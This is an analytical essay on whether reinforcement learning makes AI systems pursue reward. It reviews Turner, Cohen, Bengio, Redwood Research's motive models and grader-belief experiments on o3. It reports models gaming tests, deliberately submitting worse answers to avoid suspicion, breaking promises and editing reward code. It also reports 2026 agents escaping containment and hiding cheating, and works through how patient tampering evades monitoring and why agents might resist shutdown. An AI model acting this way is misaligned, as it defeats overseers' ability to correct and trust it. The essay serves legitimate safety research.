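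A commenter on Cohen's essay described a monk who understands that a narcotic would feel better than any meditation, but refuses it because it would change what he cares about. The commenter also suggested that an agent might chase a high score because it is competitive or likes games, with no ultimate interest in reward. Cohen replied that the deeper motive makes no difference. If Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House, one could predict his arrest without knowing why he wanted to go in. Likewise, an agent that pursues reward for another reason is still pursuing reward, and the rest of the argument applies to it.

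The comparison works only if we already know that Snowden is on his way. Premise 4 is about whether the agent will pursue reward at all when it isn't playing a new game, and that could depend on its deeper motive. One agent might pursue reward everywhere, while another might pursue the score whenever it meets an unfamiliar game but do its other work out of habits learned in training. If no task offers a chance to tamper, the two can earn exactly the same reward. Cohen's example gives no reason to expect training to produce the first agent rather than the second.

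Cohen also argues that an agent would try a successful strategy elsewhere and find that it works there too. But on familiar tasks the second agent's habits already earn full reward, so it would gain nothing by switching strategy. Cohen's argument gets stronger as the tasks become more varied, because the second agent then needs more separate habits, or a very broad idea of what counts as an unfamiliar game. Turner himself noted in 2022 that if an agent trains on both mazes and sonnets, every task could strengthen thinking about reward, whereas each specialised skill is strengthened only by its own task. A developer who trains a model on thousands of different environments is closer to Cohen's case than one who trains it on chess.

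### Whether people are a counterexample

Turner and Pope think that much of human motivation comes from reinforcement learning in the brain. But people mostly do not make the brain's reward signal their main goal. They come to care about their friends or their dogs, and many would refuse a device that stimulated their reward circuits directly. If reinforcement learning in people usually leads to goals other than reward, it might do the same in machines.

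Cohen replies that the comparison fails because people are not pure reinforcement learners. Adolescents feel sexual attraction before any experience could have rewarded it, and experiments with infants have found much behaviour that nobody taught them. If evolution built some goals directly into the brain, it is not surprising that people do not pursue reinforcement above everything else. Cohen also suspects that some instincts work specifically against shortcuts to pleasure. For example, someone who is full could keep chewing food and spitting it out, but most people find the idea disgusting and pointless.

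A defender of Turner and Pope objected that Cohen had misread them, since their account includes innate reward circuits and a large amount of learning by prediction. This answers part of the complaint, but Cohen's examples are of an innate desire for contact with other people, which is different from an innate circuit that rewards it.

Cohen says that goals from another source would explain why people do not chase reinforcement. If he is right, the human example gives little support to Turner's view. But his explanation also weakens his own view when applied to a language model, which already has tendencies from pretraining and fine-tuning that reward did not give it. These tendencies may be much weaker than human instincts, and long training on reward may gradually remove them, but they make such a model a poor example of the pure reinforcement learner that Cohen contrasts with people.

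### A frozen network that follows reward

Turner limited his 2022 argument mainly to "model-free policy gradient" methods such as REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly from sampled rewards without building a model of the environment or planning with one. The writer Gwern Branwen argues that this restriction is not enough to establish Turner's conclusion, because a model-free method can train a network that itself carries out a more sophisticated procedure. He adapts an example from the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick.

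An agent chooses repeatedly between a left and a right lever, only one of which gives reward. In the first version, REINFORCE trains a simple network that receives no input, and the network learns to pull left. If the experimenter then stops training and switches the reward to the right lever, the network keeps pulling left and gets no reward. Even if training resumes, the network unlearns its old choice slowly. This network fits Turner's description well.

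In the second version, the same method trains a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. The network receives its past rewards as input, and the levers sometimes swap places during training. After a swap, this network pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches to the right one. Its weights are frozen throughout, so the switch cannot come from further training. The earlier training gave it a procedure for working out which lever gives reward.

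The number of failures that justifies changing levers depends on how rare swaps are and how reliably each lever gives a reward. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%. A failure on the previously good lever is then four times as likely if the levers have been swapped. If the odds of a swap start at 1 to 1,000, five failures in a row multiply them by 4⁵, or 1,024, making a swap slightly more likely than not. An ideal reasoner would change levers at about that point, and a well-trained network can approximate this without anyone having programmed Bayes' rule into it.

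Gwern concludes that even if a training method does no planning, we cannot infer that the systems it trains will not plan. Evolution, which does not plan, produced people who do. He also claims that language models do optimise reward, because they have learned from text by and about people who plan. The lever example gives much less support to this second claim. The network receives its reward history as an input and can only choose between two levers. Gwern points out that a one-line rule could replace it: repeat the last choice if recent rewards are high, and otherwise switch. The example shows that a system can adapt to reward after training has ended, which is relevant to the deployed chatbot with fixed weights, but that chatbot usually receives no record of rewards. A coding agent that reads its test results is a closer match, because those results indicate how well it is scoring.

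Some systems optimise a score by design. A scaffold can have a language model write 100 answers, run each through a reward model and return the one with the highest score. This search optimises the reward model's output even if the language model has never represented reward. Turner thinks the share of a system's computation used for such searches is probably the key factor in whether his argument applies to other kinds of agent.

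### What Turner changed in 2025

Turner returned to the question in December 2025, after developers had seen language models cheat on many programming tasks. In *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he argues that nearly all of this cheating was specification gaming, such as writing the expected test answers into the code. His 2022 prediction was about systems that try to raise the reward signal for its own sake. He still holds that reward is not by definition a trained system's goal, that reward functions in realistic settings do not represent goals, and that systems trained by reinforcement learning will not primarily optimise the signal.

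Turner withdrew one supporting argument. In 2022 he had reasoned that reward could become a system's main goal only if thoughts about reward were present early in training, and that an agent at that stage would not yet have a concept of reward. People, similarly, learn to value their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But a language model's pretraining data includes text about reinforcement learning, reward and reward-maximising AI, which it is trained on before it receives any reward. Thoughts about reward can therefore occur from the start, and by Turner's account of training, reward can strengthen them.

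Turner has two other reasons for now considering reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. Models may have absorbed the stereotype that clever AIs always seek reward, and may act it out once they regard themselves as clever AIs. Giving a language model a chosen priority has also proved easier than he expected, and reward could be that priority.

He still predicts that it will not happen spontaneously. He says he would be wrong if researchers published a system that chose a higher reward signal over completing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks. The system would have to try to influence the signal itself, and the behaviour would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or demonstrations of doing so. He also predicts that nobody will show such behaviour arising independently of what models have read about AI.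 Researchers could refute this by reproducing the result in a model that had never seen text about AI, showing that it persists after they remove the stereotype of the misbehaving AI, or tracing it to the reinforcement learning alone.

These conditions are strict enough to exclude the version of o3 that gave an even number to please a grader, because it did not tamper with the reward signal. Both of Turner's predictions could prove correct even if models routinely worked for the grader's approval and ignored the user.

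He also points out that a model's written reasoning is weak evidence about motive. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a pattern from text about AI. Or it may be pursuing reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake. Turner said in 2025 that nobody had a reliable way to tell why a model had acted as it did. OpenAI has since described a test that involves training two copies of a model on opposite accounts of what its grader rewards.

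Readers of the post disagreed about how much the distinction matters. One thought that models like o3 do seem to want to "solve the task", with "the task" meaning something closer to what earns reward than to what people intended. But this reader doubted that o3 would short-circuit its reward if it could. Another saw little practical difference unless the system had a chance to overwrite its stored reward, and found it hard to believe that training would ever make a system want to do that. A third found literal reward-seeking quite plausible, arguing that many people would stimulate their own reward circuits if they could do it reliably, and that most avoid drugs because drugs are a poor way to get reward over a lifetime.

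*Reward Is the Optimization Target of Capabilities Researchers* similarly separates two possible meanings of Turner's thesis. The first is that a trained system will not rewrite the machinery that calculates its reward, and the second is that it will not try to score highly on the original reward function. The second could be false even if the first is true. Bengio and Cohen's argument needs the first to be false as well, since its conclusion is about control of the reward channel. Specification gaming therefore supports premise 4 only indirectly. It shows that a system can aim for a high score instead of what its developers intended, but leaves open whether the system would also try to control the memory location where the score is stored.

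### Whether Bengio assumes the conclusion

In the same post, Turner accuses Bengio of claiming that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers by definition. He first made this complaint after Bengio's talk at an AI alignment workshop, and reported that Bengio rejected it in conversation and later seemed to soften the claim. A reader of Turner's account suspected a misunderstanding, since Bengio might have meant only that training searches for a policy with high reward, which Turner does not dispute.

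Most of what Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 does not fit the accusation. They describe training as a search for a policy that maximises reward, which describes the procedure. They call tampering optimal as measured by long-term expected reward, and say only that it is "plausible" that a sufficiently intelligent agent would do it. They allow that a simple agent may merely associate high reward with doing what people ask. They also use the coin-collecting agent to show that training can instil the wrong goal, which would make no sense if every trained agent wanted reward by definition.

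The exception is the flat statement by Bengio and colleagues that a trained agent "continues trying" to maximise the rewards it anticipates. They give no evidence for this, and the later steps depend on it. If the statement is read loosely enough to cover the coin agent, which heads for the place where reward used to come, then almost any trained habit counts as trying to maximise anticipated reward, and nothing about memory locations follows. On a stricter reading, the statement is premise 4 itself. So Turner is wrong about the paper as a whole, but his criticism fits this sentence, which assumes what the paper needs to show.

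### Which motives would survive training

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, offer a way to compare the rival predictions. Their behavioural selection model treats a system's decisions as the product of many internal patterns, which gain or lose influence depending on the behaviour they cause. A motive is a pattern that favours actions the system expects to lead to a particular result. To predict whether a motive will survive, one asks what it would make the system do and whether that would increase the motive's influence.

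For a coding agent whose reward combines the number of tests passed with a reward model's score, the main chain of causes is

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence on the deployed system → later effects in the world

Suppose one of ten tests is faulty and rejects correct code. A system that wants only to write correct code passes nine, while one that wants to pass the tests passes all ten, so training favours the second system. The developers' intended motive is at a disadvantage wherever the reward is flawed in this way.

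Several kinds of motive can lead a system to earn the highest possible reward. It might want the reward itself. It might have a long-term goal in the world, and seek reward in training so that it is deployed with that goal intact; Mallen and Shlegeris call this a schemer. Or it might have a patchwork of narrower motives, such as passing tests when there are tests and getting high scores from the reward model when there is one, that together produce the same behaviour. Turner's picture of training is closest to the patchwork. In principle, systems with any of these motives can do equally well, so we can't tell from a high score which one a system has. *Fitness-Seekers*, a follow-up from Redwood Research, adds that even if a system aims at being selected, there is no special reason to expect it to pursue reward in particular.

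The model also shows why a motive to tamper might fail to take hold. A system might want a high number in the log file where the developers record its rewards. If it edits the log without changing the reward that the training program uses, the edit doesn't affect the weights, so training doesn't strengthen the motive. But if the system can't alter the log and can raise the number only by passing the tests, the motive leads it to earn high reward, and training could strengthen it.

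When several motives earn equal reward, the outcome depends on which were more likely to begin with. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian inference, where reward is the evidence and everything else is the prior. If a patchwork of specific motives starts out a hundred times as likely as a single drive for reward, and both score equally well, the patchwork remains a hundred times as likely. Pretraining contributes to this prior, and it seems to matter a good deal at present, since many models finish training without trying cheats that would have been rewarded. A single general motive may take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of specific ones, but following a habit takes less computation than working out each time what the grader will reward.

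Variety in training matters for much the same reason as it does in Cohen's video games. Each time a system meets an environment that none of its existing habits fit, but can still work out what would score well there, the update strengthens the more general motive. If developers use only a few kinds of reward function, one narrow motive for each may be enough.

Developers also test models before release and retrain those that behave badly. They might, for instance, credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A system that cares only about its reward on the current task would accept, and the developers would then try to train the motive out of it. A schemer would have reason to decline, so this kind of testing could remove reward-seekers and leave schemers.

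Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their model would predict little if the order of events in training matters a lot. A system that is penalised a few times for an early cheat may never try it again, even though a subtler version would have earned more reward than honest work. Two training runs with the same reward function could then produce systems with different motives.

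## Evidence from trained models

Most of the misbehaviour that researchers have documented in models trained on reward is specification gaming. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had used code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had run in the same setup. Højmark and colleagues review such cases and describe one in which an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

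The scoring worked as built in both cases, so neither model tampered with its reward. The second case hints at a motive, since a model that had only learned a trick for scoring well would have no reason to consider who might check. But models can act on beliefs about a grader without writing them down, so Højmark and colleagues looked for a way to measure reward-seeking from behaviour alone.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

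To test whether models seek reward, Højmark and colleagues told them in the prompt that their grader preferred one thing and their user another, then checked which preference they followed. Some models treated the conflict as a test, including GPT-5.5, which wrote the code the user preferred. A reward-seeking model would do the same if it thought the testers were looking for loyalty to users, so the result is weak evidence either way.

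The experiment used synthetic document fine-tuning to change what the model believed before the test began. This technique continues a model's training on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks that present a false claim as fact. The model learns to predict the next token in these documents, as in pretraining, and receives no reward.

The main experiments use claims about trivial matters of coding style. In Python, a programmer can build a list with a one-line "comprehension" or with a longer loop. One set of documents describes a world in which OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher marks to comprehensions while users prefer loops. A second set reverses the two preferences. Højmark and colleagues train one copy of the model on each set, give both copies the same programming problems, and count the comprehensions. The grader gap is

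gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

Here f is a feature of the code, such as using comprehensions, and ¬f is the alternative. G is the grader and D is a rival authority, such as users. R is the share of answers with feature f among those given by the copy that holds the beliefs in brackets.

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its answers and the second in 10%. The gap is 80 percentage points, and the model has followed the grader both times. If both copies use them equally often, the gap is 0, even if that rate is 90%. A negative gap means the model followed users instead of the grader.

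The test needs a rival to the grader because early trials, in which the documents described only one authority's preference, failed. Models assumed that everyone else shared that preference. A model that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support European law, and started writing comprehensions. When the documents say that the grader and a rival disagree, a model can't assume that they want the same thing. The rivals are users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European regulation, which serves as a control because a model has little reason to follow it.

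Each side of the conflict gets about 4,600 documents and 10 million tokens. The documents describe what each party prefers but never show an AI acting on those preferences, because the model might simply copy the behaviour.

Percentage points understate changes near 0% and 100%, where a rate is close to its limit. To compare tasks, Højmark and colleagues replace each rate p with log(p / (1 − p)) before subtracting. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 0.41, and a rise from 98% to 99% counts as 0.70.

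### Checking the test on models with known motives

To check whether the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights. They trained one to please the grader, another to please users and the third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the test identified the right authority every time. The grader-pleasing version, for example, had a gap of 81 points against users. But on three other sets of coding tasks, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think their training had not fully overcome the original model's leaning. That is plausible, but it means the test does not always detect a motive that was deliberately trained in.

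They then ran the test on two reward hackers that Redwood Research had produced through reinforcement learning on coding tasks, one from gpt-oss-120b and one from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. For gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap across the three rivals rose from 33 points before this training to 86 after it. For Kimi, it rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood's staff had separately got the impression that the gpt-oss model took to reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly, which fits its larger increase.

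The increase suggests that training on one kind of cheating made the gpt-oss model more responsive to graders in general, at least when it writes code. The documents never mention the cheat that these models had learned, and a narrow habit of cheating on tests would not make a model write comprehensions for a grader that favors them.

### The grader gap during o3's training

The main result comes from four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, saved between the early and late stages of a reinforcement-learning run that aimed only at capabilities. The model had received no safety training at that point. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each snapshot, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions of conflict. They ran the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

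Averaged over all the tasks, the gap between the grader and each of its three rivals grew from the earliest snapshot to the latest, with an estimated probability of essentially 100%. The gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader, such as users and the leadership, changed much less. If later snapshots had only learned the documents better, those gaps should have grown too.

The rise was clear on short Python problems but less certain elsewhere. On a set of programming exercises that the model worked through as an agent, the probability of any rise was 66% against users, 81% against the leadership and 60% against European law. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the gap against users was more likely to have fallen than risen. Højmark and colleagues suggest that these settings may provoke less reward-seeking, or that the model recalls the implanted facts less often there.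 Bengio and Cohen's argument is about agents, but the evidence is weaker on agentic programming than on the short problems.

Late snapshots mentioned the implanted facts more often in their reasoning. To check whether this explained the trend, Højmark and colleagues counted only answers in which the model recalled the facts correctly. The average gap still grew, but on ten of the 14 sets of tasks this filter left at most 1.1% of the earliest snapshot's answers. The trend also comes from a single training run of one model, so the size of the effect in other runs or models is uncertain.

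### A promise to a supervisor

Højmark and colleagues also ran a version of the test about honesty, because preferences about list comprehensions are harmless. The model had to finish a programming task that required a certain editing tool, but to get the access it needed, it first had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It could then finish the task only by breaking that promise. One copy of the model learned from its documents that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse.

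| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the early snapshot's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late snapshot's odds by about 68. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report, gave the same pattern.

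The late snapshot already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before any of this training, so the documents did not teach it to lie. It mostly stopped once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. In one example, which Højmark and colleagues chose for illustration, the model recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure, but it reasoned that the grader would run tests, then made the promise and broke it.

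These results are a problem for the view that reward only strengthens habits. No copy was rewarded for changing its style or keeping its word, so a system acting only on habit should have behaved as before. The late snapshot changed its behaviour because its beliefs changed, as a system seeking the grader's approval would. This also gives some support to Bengio and colleagues' claim that a trained system keeps acting for anticipated reward after the rewards stop.

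The support is only partial, because the results fit either a general desire for reward or a collection of separate motives that includes "when writing code, do what the checker likes". The model could also regard the grader as an expert on good code, since some of the invented documents present high marks as a sign of skill. That wouldn't easily explain why the gap grew between snapshots trained on the same documents, or why the model gave more weight to the grader's supposed preference for finished tasks than to an explicit demand for honesty.

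The method could also stop working. Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents many times to get reliable results, so a gap near zero on a new model might mean only that the documents had failed to plant the belief. A more capable model might notice that the belief was planted and hide its real preferences.

### Reasoning about graders

Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, writing for OpenAI in March 2026, studied the same o3 run by reading the model's written reasoning. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the scenario the model has been given. This is broader than reward-seeking, because a model can think about its grader and then ignore it.

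Metagaming rose during the run, both on alignment tests and on hard engineering tasks. On the alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model remarked that this looked like an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the run included no alignment training. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise in metagaming, because it also occurred on a task where the reasoning stayed roughly the same length. The model also searched its working environment for a grader more often.

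More reasoning about graders did not always mean worse behaviour. In one test, the model answered a survey privately and then had to give a safety board a copy. It reasoned increasingly about what the environment might reward, but its rate of misaligned actions started high and showed no clear net change. The rate of successful reward hacking across the run's training environments also stayed very low. Reasoning about graders may have grown anyway because a good guess about what the grader checks also helps with honest work.

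OpenAI then gave o3 further training, including safety training, before releasing it. The effects differed widely from test to test.

| Test | Answers with metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Underperforming on questions to avoid restrictions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Reporting on an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | No figure given |

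OpenAI could not tell whether safety training, which appeared to succeed in the log test, had stopped the model from thinking about oversight or only from writing about it. Højmark and colleagues ran their belief test only on snapshots from before safety training, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities either.

Anthropic has found signs that models can be aware of grading without mentioning it in their reasoning. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a monitor of the network's internal activity. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, the monitor detected awareness of grading although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. For the later Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that the network represented environments differently depending on how easily it could exploit them, and that the difference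 grew during training. A summary of the findings by Digital Applied (2026) puts unstated awareness of grading at about 24% of episodes in the coding environments most open to exploitation, and active exploitation at 6%.

Anthropic's most useful result came from suppressing Fable 5's internal representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation had helped the model earn reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) nevertheless class these results as evidence of grader awareness, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking. Losing that awareness could lower the reward of a model that doesn't seek reward, just as an honest student would do worse in an exam without knowing what the examiner was looking for.

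### Models that change their own reward

Evidence of reward tampering is much scarcer. The clearest recent case is the two models from Redwood Research, which learned to tamper with their reward function by editing the files containing the tests that scored their work. Redwood rewarded any solution that passed the tests, without checking how the model had reached it. The result confirms that training will strengthen tampering once a model has tried it and been rewarded. But to support their argument, Bengio and colleagues need evidence of a model that tries to tamper with its reward channel without having been rewarded for tampering before.

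Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such a model in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a language model on a sequence of tasks that allowed increasingly serious cheating. In the first, it could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. They then tested the model on a final task, which it had never trained on, that gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. Any tampering there would have to generalise from the milder cheating.

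The model trained on the sequence rewrote the reward code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about one in 730. In 7 of those, it also edited the tests that could have exposed the change. A comparison model not trained on the sequence never tampered in 100,000 attempts. Turner cites the experiment as support for his view but gives the count as 8 in 33,000, which is close to the 7 concealed edits but well below the total of 45.

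On either count, the model passed up nearly every chance to tamper, which is evidence against a strong general desire for reward. But even tampering this rare could become more common if the model kept training. A procedure that samples 16 answers per question, as DeepSeek's does, would produce an edit about once in 46 questions at the paper's rate, and about once in 260 at Turner's. If the edit raised the reward, training would make such edits more frequent. The experiment also used a 2024 model trained with much less reinforcement learning than current systems, so it is poor evidence about how often those systems would tamper.

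Cheating may lead to other kinds of misbehaviour even without tampering. Højmark and colleagues cite *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 paper by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which found that rewarding a model for behaviour its developers did not intend can make it misaligned in unrelated situations. One partial remedy is to tell the model during training that the cheat is allowed, so that cheating no longer means defying its developers.

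OpenAI ran some of the same tests on o3 and found no misaligned behaviour. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because o3 had rarely succeeded at reward hacking during the run. Even when earning reward by cheating makes a model generally untrustworthy, the model might never make reward its goal.

### The incidents of 2026

In the months before September 2026, agents from leading AI companies acted against their instructions in several serious incidents. Some escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection. Some coordinated on goals that nobody had given them, including cyberattacks. Bengio told the UN Security Council that agents had altered their answers to hide their cheating. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed further cases, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026).

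In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio traces this behaviour to the two main stages of training. In pretraining, models imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, so the patterns they learn include those goals. Reinforcement learning then adds the goals of completing tasks and pleasing raters. Bengio argues that the resulting system searches for actions likely to achieve its goals, and that larger models with more training search better. He suggests predicting what more capable agents will do by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do.

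Flattery is his simplest example, since raters often prefer agreeable answers to true ones. He suggests that self-preservation may come from both stages, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal and because self-preservation is common in human writing. He attributes coordination to overlapping goals, which give several agents a reason to communicate and work together.

Bengio also states that he uses words like "seek" as shorthand, meaning only that a trained system behaves as if it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded. This is more cautious than the 2025 paper's flat statement that a trained agent continues trying to maximise reward, but it is less specific. Training used a stored number to reward finished tasks and satisfied raters, so a system that behaves as if it were pursuing "whatever was rewarded" might be pursuing finished tasks, the raters' satisfaction or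 the number itself.

Two explanations simpler than the pursuit of reward can each account for the main features of the incidents. An agent might be fixated on finishing its assigned task, with no interest in how anyone scores it. Or it might be reproducing patterns from human text, which contains many examples of people cheating, escaping and conspiring.

| Behaviour | Pursuit of reward | Fixation on the task | Imitation of people |
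|---|---|---|---|
| Escaping containment to cheat | Cheating raises the score | The barrier stands in the way of finishing | Stories and reports describe such escapes |
| Hiding the cheating | A grader that noticed would lower the score | Someone who noticed would stop the work | People who cheat usually hide it |
| Coordinated attacks nobody asked for | The attack helps several agents score well | The attack is a step towards a task | People form groups and attack rivals |

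The incidents alone therefore don't support Bengio's explanation over the others. The third row is the hardest to explain by task fixation, because the agents' goals went beyond anything in their instructions, but even there an attack could have begun as a way to achieve an assigned goal. Imitation is only partly a rival explanation, because Bengio includes it among the causes.

The experiments on o3 distinguish better between the explanations. Imitation alone does not explain why the grader gap grew during reinforcement learning, since all four snapshots had the same pretraining. Nor does fixation on the task explain why the late snapshot usually gave up its task once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. At least in o3, beliefs about the grader had a large influence of their own. A similar test on the agents behind the incidents would show whether they had the same motive, for instance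 by checking whether they still cheated when they believed that nobody would score the attempt.

### Bearing on the five premises

The evidence supports some of the argument's premises much more than others. The first two premises are that the reward channel is part of the agent's world and that controlling it can earn more reward than doing the task. Both held on a small scale for Redwood's models, which could edit the files that tested their work and were rewarded for doing so. Developers can prevent models from editing their tests, so the result does not show that every reward channel can be exploited.

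The o3 results are the best evidence so far for premise 4, that training produces a system that acts for the reward it expects. They show that the model's behaviour follows its beliefs about the grader, and that the influence of these beliefs grew with training. But the premise covers whatever the channel delivers, including a number the agent has written there itself. Højmark and colleagues gave their models no opportunity to write their own reward. Denison and colleagues did give their model one, and it almost never did so. MacDiarmid and colleagues' finding does not change the case for premise 4, since misbehaviour can spread without reward becoming the goal.

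Premise 5 is that a sufficiently capable system can carry out its plan against human opposition. The incidents are some evidence for this because agents did escape containment, but escaping a test environment is far easier than holding off people who are trying to regain control. None of the experiments on graders tests premise 3, which requires reward to matter over a long horizon. Their tasks were mostly short, and an agent can have good reason to deceive a grader for an hour without caring what happens afterwards.

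## From wanting reward to resisting shutdown

Even if premise 4 is true and a system chooses its actions for the reward it expects from them, it might still let people switch it off. Such a system values staying in operation only as a way of getting reward, so it has reason to resist shutdown only if shutdown would reduce its reward. Resistance can also fail, and the system may lose more by trying than it could have gained.

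### The value of waiting

Suppose a system earns a reward of 0.6 per step from honest work and could get 1 per step by tampering with its reward channel. If the operators catch it tampering, they cut off all further reward. For simplicity, suppose also that they catch it immediately or never. The chance of being caught is 50% if it tampers now, but only 5% if it first works honestly for 50 steps and learns how the operators monitor it.

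With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step for ever is worth 100. Honest work is then worth 0.6 × 100 = 60, and tampering at once is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50. The value of waiting is the honest pay for 50 steps plus the discounted value of tampering afterwards:

0.6 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) / (1 − 0.99) + 0.99⁵⁰ × 0.95 × 100 ≈ 23.7 + 57.5 ≈ 81

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, reward that starts 50 steps away keeps about 60.5% of its value, since 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.605. With γ = 0.9, it keeps only about 0.5%.

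| Plan | Value with γ = 0.99 | Value with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work for ever | 60 | 6 |
| Tampering at once, 50% risk | 50 | 5 |
| 50 honest steps, then tampering at 5% risk | 23.7 + 57.5 ≈ 81 | 5.97 + 0.05 ≈ 6.02 |

The patient system gains 35% by planning to tamper later, while the impatient one gains 0.3%. Both do honest work for the first 50 steps, so an observer could not tell them apart during that time.

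The impatient system still gains slightly because, in this example, it gives up nothing by waiting for a good opportunity. Once the risk has fallen to 5%, tampering is worth 9.5 to it and honest work only 6. The discount factor cancels out of that comparison, so tampering is worth more than honest work whenever the risk is below 40%. A short horizon therefore doesn't stop a system from tampering when the risk is low.

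A short horizon makes the system unwilling to give up reward now for an opportunity later. Suppose preparing to tamper takes a tenth of the system's effort, so that it gets only 0.54 per step while it prepares. The plan is still worth about 79 to the patient system, well above the 60 it would get by staying honest. To the impatient system the plan is worth about 5.4, which is less than it would get without tampering. Shutdown would deprive the patient system of 100 steps' worth of honest reward and the impatient one of only 10, which limits how much reward each would give up to avoid it.

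### Episodes and fitness-seekers

Developers of language models mostly set the horizon by ending the episode, as DeepSeek did. A system that wants only the reward for its current episode has a reason to resist being interrupted before its work is scored, but no reason to resist being switched off afterward.

In *Fitness-Seekers*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current one, so an episode can be shorter or longer than a conversation. If developers train a model to check its own work and reward the checking separately, the work and the check are different episodes, even in a single conversation. If they reward many conversations jointly, they all belong to one episode. A model that gets its reward after building one training environment has little time to overpower anyone, but a model that regards its whole period of use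 as a single episode might have enough time.

It is hard to predict what such a model would do after release, when it may receive no rewards. Mallen thinks developers may continue training it during use. The model might also act as though it were still in training, since a model that stopped pursuing reward whenever it believed training was over would sometimes be wrong and lose reward.

Mallen uses "fitness-seeker" for any system that aims to be reinforced or selected, or aims at something close to that, such as reward. He describes three idealised kinds, which differ in how much reason they have to take over.

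A reward-on-the-episode seeker tries to get a high reward for the current episode. If it found a bug that let it overwrite the number used in training, it would do so even if the developers' log still showed a low score. It would try to take over only if the episode were long enough, or if copies in different episodes cooperated. Mallen expects developers to notice such a system early, because it should accept an honest offer of high reward for misbehaving, such as full control of its own training inside an isolated container. But it may not believe the offer, and developers who train it not to take such offers may only make it more suspicious.

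A return-on-the-action seeker cares only about the discounted sum of the rewards that follow its current action. When developers give one reward at the end of an episode, it behaves just like the previous system. But taking over with a single action is nearly impossible, so a takeover would need many coordinated actions. Once the system gained control of the reward, it would have no selfish reason to reward the earlier actions that had helped. Mallen finds this only mildly reassuring, because by then the system would give up almost nothing by rewarding them.

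A deployment influence-seeker will give up reward to be the system that does the work after release. It would turn down the offer of a container to keep its aims hidden. It also has the most direct reason to resist shutdown and replacement, because either would end its influence, and total power would remove both threats. Once it is in use and can gain little more influence in the near term, even a slight concern for its influence in later years could start to determine what it does.

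Of the three systems, the one with the strongest motive to stay on therefore doesn't seek reward for its own sake. Such systems, like schemers, may remain after developers remove the reward-seekers they notice. Real systems would probably have mixed motives, which could make them better or worse. Once a system believed that nobody was scoring it, it might act on a little concern for people or a little long-term ambition.

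### A price for accepting shutdown

A reward-seeker that expected its reward to arrive anyway would have no reason to object to shutdown. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, provides a setting in which to make this precise. An agent knows that people may press a button that turns it off. It can leave the button alone, in which case they press it with probability g. It can try to prevent this, which lowers the probability to f, or try to cause it, which raises the probability. Let U be the value the agent expects if nobody presses the button, and P the value it expects if somebody does. For an agent that maximises expected reward, prevention is worth

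(g − f) × (U − P)

Suppose that prevention would cut the risk of shutdown from 10% to 2%, and that shutdown ends all reward, so P = 0. For the honest worker with γ = 0.99, U is 60 and prevention is worth 0.08 × 60 = 4.8, or eight steps of reward. With γ = 0.9, U is 6 and prevention is worth 0.48, less than one step of reward. If the operators could credibly promise reward worth exactly U after shutdown, prevention would be worth nothing. If they promised more than U, the agent would get more reward by having someone press the button.

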